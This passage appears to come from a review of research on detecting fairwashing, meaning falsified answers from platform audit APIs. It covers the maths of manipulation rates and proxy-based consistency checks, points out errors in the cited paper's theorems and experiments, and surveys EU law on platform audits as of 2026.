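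Even this bound overstates what the auditor can achieve, because it ignores the direction of the gap. A sample in which women do 25 points better counts as close to a true gap of 20 points in favour of men. If the sample must also show the correct direction, she can protect at most 85 decisions, compared with about 80 for a random sample, and the gap can reach 91.5 points. An auditor who wants to measure the gap accurately therefore gives up most of the advantage of choosing her queries.

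In experiments on the student exam data, linear models and neural networks could not widen the gap as far as the bounds allow for a company with unlimited flexibility. Choosing cases close to the model's decision boundary restricted both kinds of model, especially neural networks, more than random sampling did.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the auditor's private labels against a platform that lies during the audit. The labels can't reveal a platform that answers truthfully and changes its model later, because it makes no extra errors on the audited cases. Verma and colleagues don't distinguish between these two kinds of manipulation when they write that private priors "can mitigate such manipulation under certain conditions".

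A second audit with new labelled cases might detect the manipulation. To reach a gap of 80 points, the lender must reverse 600 of its 2,000 decisions, which could raise its error rate by up to 30 points. But if the lender recognises the new queries, it can answer them with the old model. If it doesn't, the auditor can measure the gap directly without labels.

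## Checking the API against an imperfect second source, and what this asks of regulators, 2026

Private labels are expensive, and public pages rarely show exactly what an API reports. In March 2026, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues published *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, a new version of their API paper. It covers the case where an auditor's consistency proxy is sometimes wrong, so she has to tell the proxy's errors apart from the platform's lies.

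In the Two-Source Audit Model, the auditor measures disparate impact on the API's answers. She also uses a proxy to predict some of those answers from a second source that the platform has not falsified. She flags the platform as unfair if disparate impact is below 0.8, and as manipulative if too many predictions don't match the API's answers.

### How many answers a platform must falsify

Suppose a lender accepts 500 of 1,000 men and 120 of 1,000 women, a disparate impact of 0.24. To reach 0.8, it has to show the auditor 400 accepted women, so it presents 280 of its 880 refusals of women as acceptances. Its manipulation rate, the share of those refusals that it changes, is 32%.

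For the general case, let μ be the true disparate impact and *Y* the men's acceptance rate, so that the women's rate is μ*Y*. If the platform changes a share γ of the women's refusals, it reports a women's acceptance rate of μ*Y* + γ(1 − μ*Y*). Dividing by *Y* gives a reported disparate impact of μ + γ(1/*Y* − μ). This equals 0.8 when

γ = (0.8 − μ) / (1/*Y* − μ)

For this lender, that is 0.56/1.76, or 0.32. A lender that accepts 350 women instead of 120 has a disparate impact of 0.7 and needs to change only 50 of 650 refusals, or 7.7%.

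The paper's Theorem 1 gives a different rate, ε/(0.8 − 1/*Y*), where ε is the margin of error of the auditor's estimate. Since *Y* is at most 1, 1/*Y* is at least 1, so the denominator and the manipulation rate are negative for every platform. The proof goes wrong by replacing the true disparate impact with the limit of 0.8, because a platform already at the limit doesn't have to change anything.

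Theorem 3, the paper's formula for the auditor's budget, uses the same negative rate, so it can't work as printed. The auditor can substitute the corrected rate, but she doesn't know μ, so she has to decide how much unfairness she wants to be able to detect.

### Telling lies from proxy errors

The paper's example is a hiring tool whose API has a field for gender, while its public application form takes only a CV. The auditor guesses gender from first names. If the form refuses Alice, the auditor expects the API to report that a woman was refused. A mismatch means either that the auditor guessed Alice's gender wrong or that the API gave a different decision from the form.

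If the proxy is right 94.2% of the time, an honest platform will produce about seven mismatches in 127 checks. It will produce 12 or fewer about 97% of the time, so an auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false accusation can flag any platform with 13 or more.

On a dishonest platform, a mismatch occurs when the proxy is right and the API's answer is false, or when the proxy is wrong and the answer is true. With *p* for the proxy's accuracy, the probability is

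γ*p* + (1 − γ)(1 − *p*)

At a manipulation rate of 32%, the expected mismatch rate is 34%, or about 43 mismatches in 127 checks. The chance of seeing 12 or fewer is below one in a million.

This calculation assumes that the auditor checks only women whom the public form refused, because γ is a share of those refusals. If she draws her checks from all 2,000 applicants, only 14% of the answers are false, but she still catches the lender 99.5% of the time. She would do better to check women the API reports as accepted, since 280 of those 400 were really refused. If she can look up the same women in the public source, five checks give her a 96% chance of finding at least two mismatches, enough to flag the lender.

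With a platform this unfair, however, she hardly needs the API, which is the dilemma of 2023 again. If half of her 127 public decisions concern women, they will show a disparate impact of about 0.3, with an upper limit near 0.57, even though she gets some genders wrong. The test is more useful against milder unfairness. For the lender with a disparate impact of 0.7, about 200 checks on refused women give a 95% chance of catching the lie. She would need about 3,500 public decisions to show from those alone, with the same confidence, that the figure is below 0.8.

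In the formula given by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, manipulation raises the mismatch rate by γ(2*p* − 1), which is positive for any proxy better than a coin toss. This contradicts their conclusion that below a certain proxy quality no amount of additional data can help. With a proxy that is right only 75% of the time, about 100 checks would still catch the lender that changed 32% of refusals.

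### The census experiment

Without access to a real audit API, the authors simulated one with Adult, a public dataset of 48,842 American census records. They trained a logistic regression to predict who earned over $50,000. The model was right 76% of the time and had a disparate impact of 0.24. They used this model as the public interface and a version that accepted more women as the API.

The records contain no names, so the authors added names at random from the ten most popular girls' names and ten most popular boys' names in France in 2024. Their proxy classifies names ending in *a*, *e* or *i* as women's, those ending in *h* or *y* by coin toss, and the rest as men's. They report an accuracy of 94.2%, but Romy and Noah are the only names on this list that the proxy can misclassify. Among French adults, it would classify every Pierre and Philippe as a woman and every Manon as a man, so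 a real auditor should expect lower accuracy.

The paper reports a 70% chance of detection at a manipulation rate of 32%, with 127 checks in a total budget of 750 queries. It attributes this figure to its mismatch formula (equation 6), but with these inputs the formula gives near-certain detection, a difference the paper doesn't mention.

In a second experiment, on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, detection was close to certain, and of the two results, only this one fits the formula. The authors say detection was higher because the model there was more unfair, so the platform had to change more answers. Yet they report a manipulation rate of about 32% in both experiments, and the proxy errors were similar, at 5% and 5.8%.

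The authors also tried other ways of falsifying the answers on the census data:

| Manipulation | Manipulation level | Reported disparate impact | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a share of the refused women | 32% | 0.83 | 70% |
| Raise all women's scores | 54% | 0.82 | 57% |
| Accept the refused women with the highest scores | 30% | 0.82 | 37% |
| Accept each refused woman with a fixed probability | 36% | 0.81 | 80% |

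They write that choosing the highest-scoring women requires fewer changes and is therefore harder to detect. But disparate impact depends only on how many women are accepted. The lender in the example must accept 280 more women, whichever ones it picks, so a test that counts false answers in a random sample should find them equally often. The paper's formal description is also the same for the first and last methods, although their detection rates differ by ten points.

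These inconsistencies make the simulated detection rates hard to rely on. If the 37% figure is correct, a platform that knew of the test would choose that method and usually escape detection. In that case, the paper's claim that any manipulation large enough to look fair "is detectable" is too strong.

More checks also leave fewer queries for measuring fairness. With about 340 checks, the paper reports certain detection, but the margin of error on disparate impact grows to 57 points. A measured value of 0.80 could then mean anything from 0.23 to 1.37, which includes the model's true value of 0.24. An auditor could avoid some of this loss by checking answers she has already used to measure fairness.

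### Who measures the proxy's error

The test works only if the auditor knows how often the proxy is wrong. Suppose she asks the lender, and it tells her 34% when the true rate is 5.8%. She then expects about 43 mismatches in 127 checks and raises an alarm only if there are more than 52. The manipulation produces about 43, so the lender passes. More checks don't help, because the inflated error rate already accounts for the false answers.

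Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore want auditors to measure the error with outside sources, such as censuses, demographic surveys or journalistic investigations. An auditor would probably not believe that inferences from first names are wrong a third of the time, but she might believe a platform that blamed frequent mismatches on delays between its databases, which outsiders can't easily check.

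An independent estimate of the proxy's error rate can be wrong for a particular platform. If the proxy errs on 5.8% of the general population but on 10% of the lender's applicants, an honest lender will exceed the limit of 12 mismatches about half the time. More checks would make this false accusation more likely. The risk is greatest when the auditor is looking for mild unfairness, since a manipulation rate of 7.7% raises the mismatch rate by only about seven points. It would be safer to measure the error on a sample of the platform's own users, recruited without the platform's help.

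The lender also passes both tests if it recognises the auditor on its public form and accepts Alice there too. If it recognises only nine in ten of the auditor's checks, the chance of detection at a manipulation rate of 32% still falls from near certainty to about 30%, according to the formula.

The paper assumes that this doesn't happen and suggests that auditors change their internet addresses and imitate ordinary users, which may breach a site's terms of service. Decisions that real customers received before the audit would be harder to falsify, but enough customers would have to agree to share them.

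### Recommendations for regulators

The authors want regulators to treat unfairness and manipulation as separate findings. An unfair platform that answers honestly has to change how it treats people. If its answers are false, the regulator also has to discard the fairness measurement and find out why they were false. The test can't establish intent. According to the paper, any discrepancy between sources that should be identical "would immediately signal an intentional manipulation", but TikTok's wrong figures may have come from an outdated database. A failed test is a good reason to investigate a platform before deciding whether to fine it.

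Second, they recommend that the law guarantee auditors access to public interfaces and stop platforms from obstructing the collection of public data. Access alone isn't enough if auditors must identify themselves to get it. A regulator needs permission to collect data as an ordinary user would, without the platform knowing when.

Platforms should also have no part in measuring the proxy's error, a rule the authors compare to the independence of financial auditors. Before the audit, a regulator could publish the proxy, its error, and the population on which she measured that error. An honest platform could then object that its users differ from that population, and she could test the objection on a new sample without relying on the platform's figures.

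Finally, the regulator should fix the number of checks in advance. She would choose the mildest unfairness she wants to catch, work out the manipulation rate needed to hide it, and use that rate to calculate the number of checks. If a lender accepts half of its men and the proxy is 94.2% accurate, a 95% chance of detection takes about 20 checks on refused women when the true disparate impact is 0.24, 200 when it is 0.7, and 3,100 when it is 0.78. A fixed number also protects honest platforms, because an auditor who keeps checking until she finds too many mismatches will eventually accuse someone falsely.

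The authors suggest light monitoring to save money, with a full consistency check only when "suspicious patterns emerge". But by their own argument, a well-falsified API shows no such patterns, so the routine monitoring would have to include some checks against the second source.

### What European law provides in late 2026

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues write that the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act oblige platforms to show that their systems don't perpetuate bias. They say that platforms do this through audit APIs and that neither law addresses public interfaces. They cite the European Commission's original proposals for the two laws, from 2020 and 2021. The laws now in force differ from those proposals in ways that matter for their argument.

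The *Digital Services Act* (2022) has special rules for platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, regulators can require these companies to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms. They can also demand data, which may include training data and algorithms, according to recital 96. Article 69 lets the Commission bring its own auditors and experts to inspect a company's premises, and Article 72 lets it order access to databases and algorithms.

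The Commission therefore doesn't have to depend on an audit API. Its inspectors could, for example, compare the API's answers with the platform's own records of what users received. Those records would be a nearly perfect second source, provided the platform had not altered them too.

The law also covers public interfaces, since Article 40(12) entitles researchers to data that anyone can see on a very large platform. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list proceedings against X, AliExpress, Meta and TikTok over suspected failures to provide such data. But a platform can meet this duty with its own API, as TikTok tried to do, which gives the researcher another source that the platform controls. The paper's recommendation is still needed for data that auditors collect themselves.

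Since October 29, 2025, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) has set out how researchers can request platform data that isn't public. They apply to a national authority, which has 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a request. Researchers may ask for data they could get elsewhere if they can show the other source is unreliable, so a mismatch between an API and public pages could support an application. Platforms also must not restrict researchers' analytical tools, which makes it easier to combine sources.

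The same procedure gives the platform plenty of warning, because the authority publishes a summary of each request that includes the research topic and the data wanted. Platforms also supply the documentation that explains the data. Researchers will need it, but they shouldn't use it to measure a proxy's error.

Most lenders and employers are outside these rules because they are not very large platforms. The AI Act does cover systems that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for these systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Even then, private companies' systems already on the market will be exempt until someone substantially modifies them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

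The 2026 amendments also put AI systems in very large platforms under the Commission's AI Office, which can carry out remote and on-site inspections. Regulators may use information obtained under the Digital Services Act to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. A platform might therefore keep evidence of false answers found under one law out of a case under the other. The amendments also let companies process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias, but not pass it on to others, so outside auditors comparing ethnic groups will often still need proxies.

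Other audit methods depend on the platform's cooperation. *FairZK* (2025) describes a way to prove cryptographically that a model is fair without revealing the model. The proof took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters, but a regulator would still have to make sure that customers' decisions come from the model that was proved fair. In *P2NIA* (2025), the platform applies its model to its own data and gives the auditor a privacy-protected version of the results, but *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) points out that the platform can cheat by changing the decisions it hands over.
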